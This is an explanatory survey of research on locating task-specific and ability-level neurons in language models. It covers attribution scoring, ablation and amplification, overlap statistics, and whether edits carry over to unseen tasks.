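# Task-specific and ability-level neurons in language models, and which edits carry over to unseen tasks

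## What a neuron is, and how one is scored and changed

Almost every large language model is a transformer, a stack of layers that turns a text into a prediction of what comes next. Neurons are small units inside those layers, and a large model has one or two million of them. Since about 2021, researchers have tried to find the few neurons necessary for a particular task or ability, and then to remove, strengthen or retrain them. A task is one kind of problem as a single dataset poses and scores it, such as the school maths problems of GSM8K. An ability, such as arithmetic reasoning, is something that several datasets require. Researchers hope that changing the right neurons will also affect performance on problems that weren't used to find them. They don't yet know whether changes to neurons chosen for an ability carry over better than changes to neurons chosen for a task. The answer depends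 a good deal on how they score neurons, what they do to them, and how they compare one set with another.

### Neurons and attention heads

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has a hidden state, a long list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. The feed-forward part of a layer takes the hidden state of one token, multiplies it by a matrix of weights, passes each resulting number through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the outcome by a second matrix to get back to a list of the original length. Without the constant terms, that is

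FFN(H) = gelu(H·W₁)·W₂

where H is the hidden state and gelu is a smooth function that shrinks negative numbers to nearly zero and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged.

A neuron is one of the numbers between the two matrices, and its value on a given token is its activation. Column i of W₁ determines which hidden states give neuron i a large activation. Row i of W₂ determines what the neuron adds to the hidden state, in proportion to that activation. Newer designs such as Llama's and Qwen's replace W₁ with two matrices, apply the nonlinear function to the output of one, and multiply the result by the output of the other. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) defines a neuron as any number that goes into the last matrix, which covers both designs. The smallest of the paper's six models, Mistral-Small-24B, has 40 layers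 of 32,768 neurons, or 1.31 million in all. The largest, Mistral-Large-123B, has 2.52 million.

Attention heads carry information between tokens, which the feed-forward part cannot do because it processes each token separately. A head compares a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each token it can attend to, converts the matches into proportions with softmax, and adds up the tokens' value vectors in those proportions. Its output is a vector, whereas a neuron's activation is a single number. Models also have far fewer heads than neurons. Mistral-Small-24B has 1,280 heads, about one for every thousand neurons.

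### Three ways to score a neuron

To pick a thousand neurons out of a million, a researcher gives each one an attribution score, an estimate of how much the neuron contributes to the right answer.

The scoring method that takes the least computation is to run the model on the problems and keep the neurons with the largest activations. The gradient-based alternative goes back to *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021), which looked for the neurons behind single facts in BERT, an early Google model, and used activation size as a baseline. Each method picked about four neurons per fact. Setting the gradient-picked neurons to zero cut the probability of the right answer by 29.03% on average, compared with 1.47% for the baseline's neurons. The baseline's neurons were also nearly as active on randomly chosen prompts (2.244 on average) as on prompts that expressed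 the fact (2.472), and two facts of unrelated kinds shared almost half of these neurons. A large activation is evidence that something in the text activated the neuron, but not that the rest of the network uses the neuron for this particular answer.

A neuron can be scored by its gradient, the rate at which the model's output changes when the neuron's value changes slightly. This score can miss an important neuron, because the output may have levelled off before the neuron reaches its actual value, leaving a gradient of zero there. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. As x goes from 0 to 2, the function rises from 0 to 1 by x = 1 and then stays flat. The gradient at x = 2 is therefore zero, even though the change in x caused the entire rise.

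Their remedy, integrated gradients, is to collect the gradient at every point between a baseline and the actual value. For a neuron the baseline is an activation of zero:

Score = a × ∫₀¹ P′(α·a) dα

Here a is the neuron's actual activation, P(w) is the probability of the right answer when the neuron is held at the value w, P′ is the slope of P, and α runs from 0 to 1. In the toy example, the average slope of one half times the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change in P. In practice, researchers approximate the integral with an average over evenly spaced points. Dai and colleagues used 20 points. *Capability Localization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used 19 steps and also averaged the score over the tokens of the answer and over many examples.

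The integral starts at zero because a neuron at zero adds nothing to the hidden state, so zero represents the neuron's absence. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the exact integral equals P(a) − P(0), the probability with the neuron in place minus the probability with it set to zero. For one neuron at a time, integrated gradients therefore estimates the effect of zeroing that neuron. If a program scales up a whole layer together to save time, the scores still add up to the right total for the layer, but each neuron's share depends on the path. There are mathematical arguments for the straight path, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each of them fixes the path in advance.

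This score can miss neurons that do the same job, because the model can manage without either one as long as it has the other. The score also depends on the choice of P. Li, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, warn that a neuron can raise the probability of the right and wrong answers together. In a multiple-choice question, a neuron that merely favours answering with a letter would look helpful. They therefore measure the right option against the three wrong ones instead of against the whole vocabulary. Scoring units one by one also takes a lot of compute. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, estimate that scoring only the attention heads, in models of 8 billion parameters or more, takes about 25 GPU-days per task.

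Attribution patching starts from a pair of inputs. In an example from Han and colleagues, "The keys on the table" calls for "are" and "The key on the table" calls for "is". The exact experiment, activation patching, would run the model on one sentence, swap in a single neuron's activation from the other, and measure how far the preference for "are" over "is" moves. It would then have to do the same for every other neuron, over a million times per pair. Attribution patching replaces all those runs with a straight-line estimate:

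Score = (activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × gradient

where the gradient is that of the model's preference for the original answer over the alternative one. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3.0 after "keys" and 0.5 after "key", and a gradient of 0.2. Its score is 0.5. Another neuron with the same two activations and a gradient of zero scores nothing: it responds to grammatical number, but the choice of verb does not depend on it. A single backward pass through the network yields the gradients of all the neurons at once, which is why Han and colleagues could afford 46 tasks on six large models.

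The choice of input pair determines which neurons this score can find. A neuron that is equally active on both inputs scores zero, even if the model depends on it. For example, when 86 + 15 is compared with 86 + 16, the activity the model uses to recognise the problem as addition tends to cancel out. Integrated gradients from a zero baseline would keep such a neuron. The two methods can therefore return different sets of neurons for the same task without either being wrong, and integrated gradients is more likely to find neurons required for nearly every task.

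Attribution patching also introduces error because it assumes that the model's response is linear. Zhang and Wang checked it against exact patching on fourteen combinations of model and task, mostly for attention heads. On the five components with the largest true effects, the average error ran from 7% to 69% of the range of those effects, mainly because later layers respond nonlinearly. The approximation seems to be more accurate for neurons, at least when one reads the activation after the nonlinear function, as Han and colleagues do. Correcting for curvature reduced the error by only 2% to 7% for activations read after the function, compared with 56% to 67% for those read before it. Zhang and Wang take the small reduction as a sign that the response is already close to linear.

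Some of the more alarming figures also concern parts of the network other than neurons. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports a weak match (R² of 0.27) between the estimated and measured effects of connections between components. *AtP* (2024) traces many overlooked components to attention heads with a saturated softmax, where the gradient is a poor guide to a component's effect.

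Averaging over more examples may not remove the error, because the same heads tend to get the same wrong estimate across prompts, as Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*. For feed-forward neurons on a single prompt, they found that many errors share one sign. This matters less when selecting only the top 0.1%, since shifting all the scores by the same amount doesn't change their order.

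### Three ways to change a neuron

A score is only a prediction, and the usual test is to edit the neurons and see what happens.

Ablation replaces a neuron's activation with another value while the model runs, which removes the neuron's contribution. The replacement may be zero, the neuron's average over a body of text, or its value on an alternative input. Han and colleagues compared all three in Qwen2.5-32B by ablating the top 0.1% of neurons for one formal-reasoning task and measuring accuracy on other formal-reasoning tasks. Accuracy fell by 32.9 percentage points with values from the alternative input, by 8.0 with averages and by 6.2 with zeros. The first drop is much larger because values from the alternative input add information that favours the wrong answer, as well as removing useful information. Zeros and averages can put the network in a state that never occurs in ordinary use,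 so part of the drop they cause may be general damage. Ablation figures from papers that used different replacement values are therefore not comparable.

Amplification multiplies a neuron's activation, usually by two. Dai and colleagues raised the probability of the right answer by 31.17% on average this way. Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and added a control with equally many random neurons. Doubling the located neurons raised the probability of the right answer in 85.1% of cases, and doubling random ones raised it in 72.3%. Zeroing random neurons lowered the probability in 82.6% of cases, more often than zeroing the located ones, which lowered it in 72.4%. These percentages measure only the direction of each change, not its size, so they do not refute Dai and colleagues' averages, but they do show that a change in the expected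 direction is weak evidence that a method has located the right neurons. The effect of doubling also depends on whether one applies it before or after the nonlinear function (Huang and colleagues' equations place the neuron before it), while zeroing has the same effect in both places.

The third edit is training. Researchers freeze every weight in the model except those of the located neurons (for neuron i, column i of W₁ and row i of W₂) and train those on examples. Huang and colleagues trained 0.15% of the neurons' parameters this way and, for comparison, an equal number of randomly chosen ones. Ablation and amplification weaken or strengthen something the model already has, whereas training also adds what the model learns from the new examples. A better score after training may therefore come from the examples rather than the choice of neurons, and the random comparison is needed to distinguish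 the two.

### Overlap, and how much of it chance would produce

Much of the evidence about tasks and abilities comes from comparing two located sets of neurons, A and B. Two measures of overlap are common. One is the share of a set, which is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in A (or in B, or the average of the two results). The other is the Jaccard index, which is the number in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The Jaccard index is always lower than the share unless the sets are identical or have nothing in common. When Huang and colleagues located neurons separately on two halves of a GSM8K sample in Llama 2 7B, the overlap was 96.42% as an average share and 93.08% as a Jaccard index. For sets of equal size, a share of s corresponds to a Jaccard index of s/(2 − s), so a share of one half is a Jaccard index of one third.

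Neither number means much without the value that chance would give. Suppose the model has N neurons and each set is a random fraction p of them. Each set then has pN members. A neuron in A has probability p of being in B as well, so the two sets have on average p²N neurons in common. The number in at least one set is pN + pN − p²N. Dividing the first by the second gives

p²N / (2pN − p²N) = p / (2 − p)

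| Fraction of all neurons in each set | Share expected by chance | Jaccard index expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 5% | 2.6% |
| 40% | 40% | 25% |

In Mistral-Small-24B, the top 0.1% is 1,311 neurons, and two random sets of that size would have one or two neurons in common. A Jaccard index of 3% between two such sets is sixty times the chance level. For two sets that each contain 5% of the neurons, 3% is barely above chance, and for sets of 40% it is far below chance.

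The formula assumes that every neuron is equally likely to end up in a set, so it can understate the overlap expected by chance. Located neurons often cluster in certain layers. If both sets come from the same half of the network, p effectively doubles, and the chance level for the top 0.1% rises from 0.05% to 0.1%. Scoring neurons by activation size raises it further, because some neurons have large activations on any text. The baseline in Dai and colleagues' experiment increased the overlap between unrelated facts in this way.

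## Why a task is tied to its dataset and an ability is not

A neuron's attribution score is usually an average over many examples, which often all come from one dataset and share more than their subject. Every problem in GSM8K, for example, is a short story in English, and every answer is a number. A neuron that helps the model follow a story, or give its answer in the expected form, contributes to nearly all the right answers, so it gets a high score even if it has nothing to do with arithmetic. Adding more GSM8K problems won't change this, since they are stories too, but adding problems from other maths datasets might. If half of the examples are bare sums, a neuron for following stories scores well only on the other half and falls behind neurons that the model needs for both kinds.

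Selecting neurons on one dataset finds those the model uses for whatever that dataset requires, including its wording, format and type of answer. Selecting on several related datasets should find mostly the neurons used for what those datasets have in common. An unseen dataset of the same kind should require that too, which is the basic reason to expect ability-level neurons to matter on unseen tasks.

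### Measuring one thing in several ways

Psychologists have reasoned like this about test questions since at least the 1950s. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) applies the same reasoning to benchmarks, the datasets researchers use to compare language models. Mathematical reasoning is a construct, a quantity that nobody can measure directly. Each benchmark for it has its own measurement errors, which may come from something as minor as confusing phrasing. Despite these errors, results on several benchmarks for the same construct should partly agree.

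Kearns names two conditions for believing that benchmark scores reflect a distinct ability such as mathematics. Convergent validity requires a model that does better than average on MATH, a set of competition problems, to also do better than average on the much harder FrontierMath. Discriminant validity requires MATH scores to correlate more strongly with FrontierMath scores than with scores on geography or history trivia. If all these scores correlate equally, they are evidence of a general skill at benchmarks and give no reason to speak of a separate mathematical ability.

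Both conditions apply to neurons. An ability-level neuron that matters for one maths dataset should also matter for others, which is the convergent condition, and it should matter less for unrelated tasks such as judging the mood of a film review. A general neuron, which matters for nearly every task, meets only the convergent condition.

Kearns's correlations don't translate directly to neurons, though, because they are computed across models. They measure whether models that are good at one thing are also good at another, while research on neurons requires correlations across the neurons of a single model. Two benchmarks can correlate strongly across models just because large models do better at everything, even if the benchmarks share no important neurons.

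*AI Evaluation* (2014) describes tasks as measuring instruments and abilities as constructs, and defines a cognitive ability as a property that allows an individual to perform well across a range of tasks. The ability is necessary for those tasks but need not be sufficient. Driving well, for example, requires spatial ability along with other skills. If ability-level neurons correspond to abilities in this sense, removing them should hurt performance on every dataset in the range, because all of them depend on the ability. Strengthening the neurons should help only on datasets where a lack of that ability was limiting the model's performance.

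### Three ways of using the words

Researchers who locate parts of language models disagree about whether the distinction between a task and an ability matters. Huang and colleagues treat a capability as an attribute that can span datasets. So besides showing that ablating the neurons they found on a dataset lowers accuracy on that dataset, they edit the neurons and test the model on other datasets. But they select the neurons from one dataset at a time and only afterwards check whether their effects extend to other datasets.

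Their own observations show why that is a risk. The neurons they found for GSM8K overlapped noticeably with those for Emotion, a dataset of texts labelled with feelings. They attribute the overlap to two shared requirements, comprehension and multiple choice. GSM8K as originally published has no answer options, so the multiple-choice requirement would come from how they posed the problems, not from school maths. They conclude that the located neurons are a "collection" of capabilities. One would also expect selecting neurons on a single dataset to produce a collection of everything that dataset requires.

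Li and colleagues consider the task a more practical level to study than the ability. In their example, a model that predicts stock prices would have to understand financial statements and news, interpret macroeconomic indicators, and work out how markets around the world affect each other, among other things. They argue that listing every ability behind a task is very difficult, if not impossible, and that each ability would need its own method for finding neurons, which may not exist. They prefer to look for the neurons that raise or lower performance on the task as a whole, an approach they call top-down.

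This is convincing for somebody who only wants better stock predictions, because a neuron that just helps with the format of the answer is still worth having. *Just aware enough* (2026), a paper on evaluating awareness in AI systems, reports a similar distinction from Hernández-Orallo, that evaluation by task suits specialised systems and evaluation by ability suits systems that have to cope with many different contexts. However, the difficulty of listing every ability is a weaker objection to pooling datasets. A researcher who averages over five maths datasets doesn't need to know what else each one requires, as long as they share one requirement and differ in the rest. The top-down approach also gives no reason to expect its edits to carry over to unseen tasks, because it keeps whatever works on the task at hand.

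Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, use "task" and "capability" interchangeably for any behaviour that doesn't rest solely on factual knowledge or memorisation. They study attention heads, not neurons. Their formal set-up represents a task by one evaluation dataset, and they find the "math heads" with 100 problems from GSM8K. They therefore locate heads at the level of a task, but they expect an effect at the level of an ability, because removing the heads should lower performance on whichever dataset is used to measure the capability. They also test the maths heads on a separate arithmetic dataset.

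Bair and colleagues call a head task-specific if removing it does substantial damage to the task and little damage to *unrelated* tasks, so a head that also matters for related tasks still qualifies. Other researchers would exclude that head because they call a component task-specific only if it matters for one dataset and hardly any other. Editing a "task-specific" component can therefore change performance on a related dataset under the first definition, but should hardly change it under the second. The heads Bair and colleagues found were necessary but not sufficient, like the abilities in *AI Evaluation*. In preliminary experiments, models that kept these heads but lost most of the others performed poorly.

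*Targeting the Benchmark* (Schlangen, 2020) distinguishes a task from its dataset and from the capabilities it requires. A task is a mapping from inputs to outputs, described in words, such as "describe this image". A dataset is a collection of examples of that mapping, and it can represent the task poorly. If every image shows a giraffe, the dataset exemplifies giraffe description rather than image description. Capabilities are what a system needs to do the task well. To check whether a model has learned the task rather than the dataset, Schlangen proposes collecting a second dataset that poses the task differently and testing the model on it without further training. The corresponding check for neurons would be to identify them on one dataset and ablate them on the other. Most neuron experiments use only one dataset per task, so we can't tell whether the neurons they find are specific to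 the task or to the dataset.

### A worked example

A hypothetical model with only five neurons worth considering can illustrate how the choice of datasets changes which neurons a researcher finds. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the model loses when each neuron is removed on its own.

| Neuron | Word problems with options | Plain arithmetic | Unseen maths set | Sentiment with options |
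|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Option-letter | 9 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Story | 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| General | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Operator | 4 | 7 | 5 | 0 |

The quantity neuron responds to amounts, and the operator neuron to whether a problem calls for adding, multiplying and so on. The option-letter neuron helps the model to answer with A, B, C or D. The sentiment dataset asks about the mood of a text and, like the word problems, offers lettered options. Assume that effects add up, so that removing two neurons costs the sum of what each costs alone. (Bair and colleagues make the same assumption about attention heads in order to search for them efficiently. It fails for components that can stand in for each other.)

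A researcher who has only the word problems and picks the two highest-scoring neurons gets the option-letter neuron and the general neuron. Removing both lowers performance by 8 points on the unseen maths set and by 16 on sentiment. The edit carries over to the unseen maths set only because it removes the general neuron, which every task depends on.

Averaging each neuron's scores on word problems and plain arithmetic changes the ranking. The general neuron now averages 8, the quantity neuron 6, the operator neuron 5.5, the option-letter neuron 4.5 and the story neuron 3.5. Removing the top two neurons lowers the score by 14 points on the unseen maths set and by 8 points on sentiment.

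Averaging over maths datasets does not remove the general neuron, because it cannot distinguish what maths requires from what all tasks require. Subtracting the sentiment scores from the averages makes this distinction. The quantity neuron stays at 6 and the operator neuron at 5.5, while the general neuron drops to 0 and the option-letter neuron to −3.5. Removing the quantity and operator neurons lowers performance on the unseen maths set by 11 points and does not lower it on sentiment.

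| Scores used to pick two neurons | Neurons picked | Loss on unseen maths | Loss on sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems only | Option-letter, general | 8 | 16 |
| Average of both maths sets | General, quantity | 14 | 8 |
| Average minus sentiment | Quantity, operator | 11 | 0 |

Which result generalises best depends on the purpose. The pair of neurons from the plain average does as much damage to performance on the unseen maths set as any two neurons could. If a paper reported only that damage, this pair would rank above the pair that affects only maths.

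Small changes to the datasets can undo the benefit of averaging. If the plain arithmetic set also had lettered options, the option-letter neuron would account for a 9-point drop on both maths sets and rank first on average. The researcher would pick the same two neurons as from the word problems alone and lose the same 8 and 16 points. Averaging removes only effects that differ between datasets, so two datasets with different formats are more useful than ten with the same format.

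Subtraction has a similar weakness, because it removes only what the comparison dataset requires. Suppose the sentiment set asked for free-text answers, so that removing the option-letter neuron did not lower the score there. Subtracting the sentiment results from those for the word problems alone would leave option-letter at 9 and story at 7, and removing those two neurons would lower the score on the unseen maths set by only one point. Subtracting the sentiment results from the average of the two maths sets would still identify the quantity and operator neurons, so pooling offers some protection against a badly chosen comparison.

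*Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) applies the subtraction step without pooling. It takes the top 0.5% of neurons for each of seven tasks and removes from every list the neurons that appear on all seven. In four models from the Olmo, Llama and Qwen families, ablating the remaining neurons lowered accuracy only on the task that had supplied them. The edits became narrow, as in the example, but no longer affected the other six tasks. Subtraction can make an edit more selective, but only pooling is supposed to make it carry over to unseen tasks.

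### How much pooling can help

How much to expect from pooling depends on how much the datasets for an ability have in common. A simple model can illustrate this, though real networks need not follow it.

We can model a neuron's score on a dataset as the sum of a shared part, which is the same for every dataset that tests the ability, and a dataset part, which is independent across datasets. Across neurons, the shared part has variance a and the dataset part has variance t. This simplifies the latent factor model that Kearns describes for benchmarks, x = Lf + e, where x lists one language model's scores, f its levels of a few underlying abilities, L how strongly each benchmark depends on each ability, and e the errors. Here there is one ability, and neurons replace language models.

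Averaging over m datasets leaves the shared part as it is and shrinks the variance of the dataset part to t/m. The averaged scores therefore have variance a + t/m. Scores on a new dataset of the same ability have variance a + t. The two sets of scores have only the shared part in common, so their covariance is a, and their correlation is

a / √((a + t/m)(a + t))

| Datasets averaged (m) | Correlation if a = 1, t = 2 | Correlation if a = 2, t = 1 |
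|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| No limit | 0.58 | 0.82 |

The model predicts that pooling datasets helps, but with quickly diminishing returns. In the middle column, going from one dataset to four gives more than half of the maximum possible improvement. It also predicts that the correlation can't exceed √(a/(a + t)), because the new dataset has requirements of its own that no other dataset could reveal. With a = 1 and t = 2, this limit is 0.58. The similarity of the datasets matters more than their number. In the right-hand column, where most of the variance is shared, a single dataset gives a higher correlation than an unlimited number does in the middle column.

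All of this holds only if the unseen task belongs to the group. A dataset that lacks the shared part has zero covariance with the average, no matter how many datasets are averaged. So when an ability-level edit fails on an unseen task, either the method found the wrong neurons or the researcher put the wrong task in the group, and we can't tell which from the failure alone.

Under this model, two halves of the same dataset have both the shared part and the dataset part in common, so their scores should correlate almost perfectly given enough examples, even if a is zero. The high overlap that Huang and colleagues found between two halves of a GSM8K sample is therefore good evidence that they used enough examples, but it is no evidence that the neurons belong to mathematical ability rather than to GSM8K.

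The maths datasets share general neurons too, so a is the sum of g, for what every task requires, and b, for what only this ability requires. The averaged scores have covariance g + b with a new maths dataset and g with an unrelated dataset. If both new datasets have the same total variance, the correlation with the unrelated one is always g/(g + b) times the correlation with the maths one, however many datasets are averaged. Pooling by itself therefore makes an edit carry over more to tasks both inside and outside the ability, in the same proportion. In the worked example, pooling reduced the damage to sentiment only because one of the maths sets happened to have the same answer format as the sentiment set.

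A correlation over all neurons is also a rough guide to the top-ranked neurons, which are the ones researchers select. We could learn more from an experiment than from the model. One could select one set of neurons using 1,000 problems from a single maths dataset and an equally large set using 250 problems from each of four maths datasets, ablate both sets in the same way, and measure accuracy on a fifth maths dataset and on an unrelated task. Huang and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Bair and colleagues all selected from one dataset at a time. Their experiments can show whether components found on a single dataset matter elsewhere, but not how those components compare with ones selected from several datasets pooled together.

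### Who decides which datasets belong together

Someone has to group the tasks before anyone can average over them, and *AI Evaluation* points out that one must conceptualise an ability before looking for exercises that require it. Schlangen noted in 2020 that the field had no theory of whether or how language competence divides into capabilities.

One option is to take the groups from existing research. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects capabilities and their evaluation datasets from the literature and links them to clusters of internal features. These features are patterns of activity in the network, not single neurons. Some of the capabilities are very broad. "Robustness", for example, covers stable meaning, resilient decisions and security against attack, and datasets for those three might have little in common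 except the label. Suppressing the clusters linked to a capability lowered the probability of right answers more than suppressing unrelated clusters did, so the links are not arbitrary. But unrelated clusters are a weak baseline, and a different grouping of the datasets might have done as well.

Another option is to borrow the groups from human psychology, as Ilić and Gignac did in a study that Kearns recounts. They took the benchmark scores of 591 language models and used a standard theory of human abilities to sort the benchmarks into fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and knowledge of particular domains. No statistical model with those groups fitted the scores acceptably. The statistical model that did fit had one factor behind every benchmark, which accounted for 65.6% of the variance, and another that combined reading and writing with domain knowledge. *Revealing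 the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) had examined whether different reasoning tasks rely on distinct abilities or on one underlying ability. According to Kearns, its analysis of 29 language models produced three factors (language modelling, reasoning and comprehension), but the fit was below the usual standard, which the paper attributed to the small sample.

These results weigh against grouping datasets by name, but perhaps less than they appear to. Kearns argues that the dominant factor largely reflects model size. Size varies between models but not between the neurons of one model, so a grouping that fails across the models on a leaderboard could still hold among the neurons of a single network. Han and colleagues test this possibility by assigning their tasks to cognitive domains and comparing the effects of ablation within and across domains.

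A third group of researchers derives abilities from neuron activity instead of naming them in advance. *Decomposing the Basic Abilities of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the same neurons are active on many tasks, some of them on exactly 15, in both a Llama and a Qwen model. It takes these recurring patterns to be basic abilities and treats each complex task as a combination of them. This partly answers Li and colleagues' worry about listing abilities. However, Dai and colleagues found that activity is a poor guide to which neurons an answer depends on, and a neuron that is active on most tasks may just be a general one. The method could also be circular. If two datasets count as one ability because they use the same neurons, that overlap can't also be a finding about the ability. The grouping has to predict something about datasets that were not used to form it.

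Datasets may seem to belong together because they share an answer format rather than an ability. *Triple Phase Transitions* (2025) measured how much information individual neurons carry about four benchmarks. The results for MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and ARC (school science questions) were very similar from neuron to neuron. The results for HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text, moderately resembled both, while those for CommonsenseQA resembled none of the others. The paper suggests that the benchmarks differ in the abilities they require and in their answer formats. Selecting neurons from pooled datasets requires separating these two explanations, which is impossible with these four benchmarks because they vary in both.

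Tasks that seem to need the same ability may also share no mechanism. *AI Evaluation* describes a program of under 1,000 lines that Sanghi and Dowe wrote in 2003 to take IQ tests. It scored an average IQ of about 96 over twelve tests, close to the human average, by recognising the type of question and switching to a routine written for that type. Averaging over the twelve tests would reveal the switching step but no reasoning ability, because the program has none. A language model could in principle also solve word problems and bare sums with separate sets of neurons. Pooling the two tasks would then dilute the signal from both sets, and we would miss both.

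*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) found that language models with about a billion parameters reached the same capability through different mechanisms. The paper concludes that no single circuit underlies a capability across model families. One model could still have ability-level neurons, since a single training run could have produced one mechanism for many datasets. But researchers have to locate those neurons again in each model, and probably recheck the grouping too.

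### Whether a task is only a narrower ability

One could object that the distinction is only a matter of degree, because solving GSM8K's short maths stories in English is also an ability, though a narrow one. The theory of human intelligence that Ilić and Gignac borrowed ranks abilities by breadth, with general intelligence at the top, about ten broad abilities such as quantitative reasoning below it, and many narrow abilities at the bottom. General neurons would correspond to the top of this hierarchy, and task-specific neurons to somewhere near the bottom or below it.

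The objection seems correct but incomplete. Nothing about a neuron marks it as belonging to a task or to an ability. In the worked example, the quantity neuron is an ability-level neuron if the other datasets involve maths. If the researcher had grouped the word problems with reading comprehension, the story neuron would have been the one to keep. But the researcher makes a different claim with each label. Saying that a neuron matters for GSM8K is a claim about that dataset, while saying that it matters for arithmetic reasoning is a prediction about datasets that nobody has tried yet.

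The prediction is more useful the more precisely it specifies the ability. Schlangen ranks such statements by how easily they could be wrong. The lowest-ranked is the claim that a task involves "the capability to do task T", which is true of every task and gives no information about any other. A claim that these neurons are used to add whole numbers, in words or in digits, with or without answer options, would be much more useful, because a single dataset of bare sums would refute it if removing the neurons did not lower performance there.

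## Finding the neurons behind a single task

An early method for finding a task's neurons looked for those whose activations predict the right answer. Later methods use gradients instead. Nearly all of this work locates neurons using one dataset per task, so it shows how far an edit carries over when nobody designed it to.

### Neurons that predict the answer

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*, call such neurons skill neurons. They studied RoBERTa-base, a small model with 12 layers, on seven classification datasets: three on sentiment, two on how one sentence relates to another, and two on topics. They adapted the model to each dataset by prompt tuning, which trains only a few artificial tokens placed before the text and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

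A neuron's score comes from its activation on those artificial tokens. On SST-2, a dataset of sentences from film reviews, the threshold is the neuron's average activation over the training sentences, and a sentence that takes the neuron above it counts as a prediction of "positive". The score is the accuracy of these predictions on new sentences, or their error rate if that is higher, because a neuron that is reliably low on positive sentences is just as informative. The best single neuron reached 91.6% accuracy on SST-2, compared with 91.8% for the whole tuned model.

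An activation can predict the answer without the model relying on it, so Wang and colleagues also added random noise to the activations. Accuracy fell much more when they added noise to the top-ranked neurons than to random ones. The same happened when they added noise to the neurons that ranked highest on film reviews and tested the model on the sentiment of tweets. Few studies locate neurons on one dataset and disturb them on another for the same kind of task. The result suggests that neurons found on a single dataset can matter beyond it, at least in a small model, but the study did not compare them with neurons selected on several sentiment datasets together.

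The method needs labelled classes. *Auxiliary Metrics Help Decoding Skill Neurons in the Wild* (2025) extends it to text generation in the 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen 1.5 by labelling question-answer pairs according to whether they call for spatial reasoning or making a metaphor.

### Whether the neurons depend on the prompt

If a neuron belongs to a task, rewording the question shouldn't matter much. Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024) tested this in *Neuron Empirical Gradient* with a different score. They moved single activations up and down in small steps and recorded the probability of the right answer. For about 97% of the neurons they sampled in Llama 2-7B, this probability changed almost linearly with small shifts. The slope is the neuron's empirical gradient. Estimating it from the ordinary gradient and the sign of the activation took 0.16 seconds on average, compared with 19 seconds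 for integrated gradients.

They then built classifiers in which neurons vote on the answer according to their slopes, and measured how well neurons found under one prompt work under another:

Robustness = (accuracy with neurons from the old prompt − chance) / (accuracy with neurons from the new prompt − chance)

Both accuracies are for the new prompt, so a value of 1 means the old neurons do as well as freshly selected ones. The test used 32 neurons, twelve prompts and one dataset, PAWS, where the task is to judge whether two sentences are paraphrases. Robustness stayed near 1 when the instructions or worked examples changed, but dropped considerably when the answers changed from "yes" and "no" to "a" and "b". The yes/no prompts also had their own instruction, but rewording the instruction made little difference elsewhere, so the answer tokens are the likely cause.

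Wang and colleagues had found the opposite. They used five different random words to stand for the labels, and the resulting neuron rankings had an average correlation of 0.87. The two results are compatible because the scores measure different things. An empirical gradient is the slope of one particular token's probability, so changing the answer token changes the quantity being measured. Wang and colleagues' score uses only activations, without reference to the answer word. A correlation over all neurons can also stay high even if many of the top 32 change rank.

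Neither result shows that an edit would still work on a new prompt, since Zhao and colleagues only read the neurons without changing them. They also sorted the neurons of Llama 2-7B by rank into groups of 64 and built a classifier from each group. Accuracy declined only gradually from the best group to the worst, and even the lowest-ranked neurons did better than guessing. Because information about the answer is spread so widely, reading it from a small set of neurons is weak evidence that the task depends on that set.

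Attention heads are similarly stable when a prompt is reworded. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) compared prompts that describe a task with prompts that only give examples of it, on tasks such as naming a country's capital. On average, 73% of a task's heads were the same for both kinds of prompt.

### Scoring only the special tokens

Much of the text in a prompt is text the model would have to process for any task, so a score that covers every token can pick up neurons for English in general. Song, He and colleagues (2024), in *Does Large Language Model Contain Task-Specific Neurons?*, looked for the tokens that matter most. They divided prompts for Llama 2-7B-chat into the task description, the worked examples, and the special tokens, which the chat format places around instructions and turns. They then added noise to one token at a time,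 in each layer, and measured the probability of the right answer. Noise on the special tokens reduced it the most.

They therefore scored neurons using only the model's error in predicting the special tokens. They computed the gradient of that error with respect to the weights that control each neuron's activation, ranked the neurons by the size of the gradient, and kept the top 5%, or 17,613 neurons.

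The eight tasks were answering questions about a passage, judging the sentiment of tweets, naming the emotion in tweets, sorting news by topic, classifying legal sentences, recognising cause and effect, judging whether a query had been clarified correctly, and matching medical questions. Song and colleagues used half of each dataset to locate neurons and the other half to test them. They inhibited neurons by multiplying their activations by 0 or 0.05 and amplified them by multiplying by 1.5 or 2, using whichever value worked best for each task.

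| Edit in Llama 2-7B-chat | Accuracy on the task that supplied the neurons | Accuracy on the other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.8% | 56.8% |
| Inhibit located neurons | 13.8% | 26.8% |
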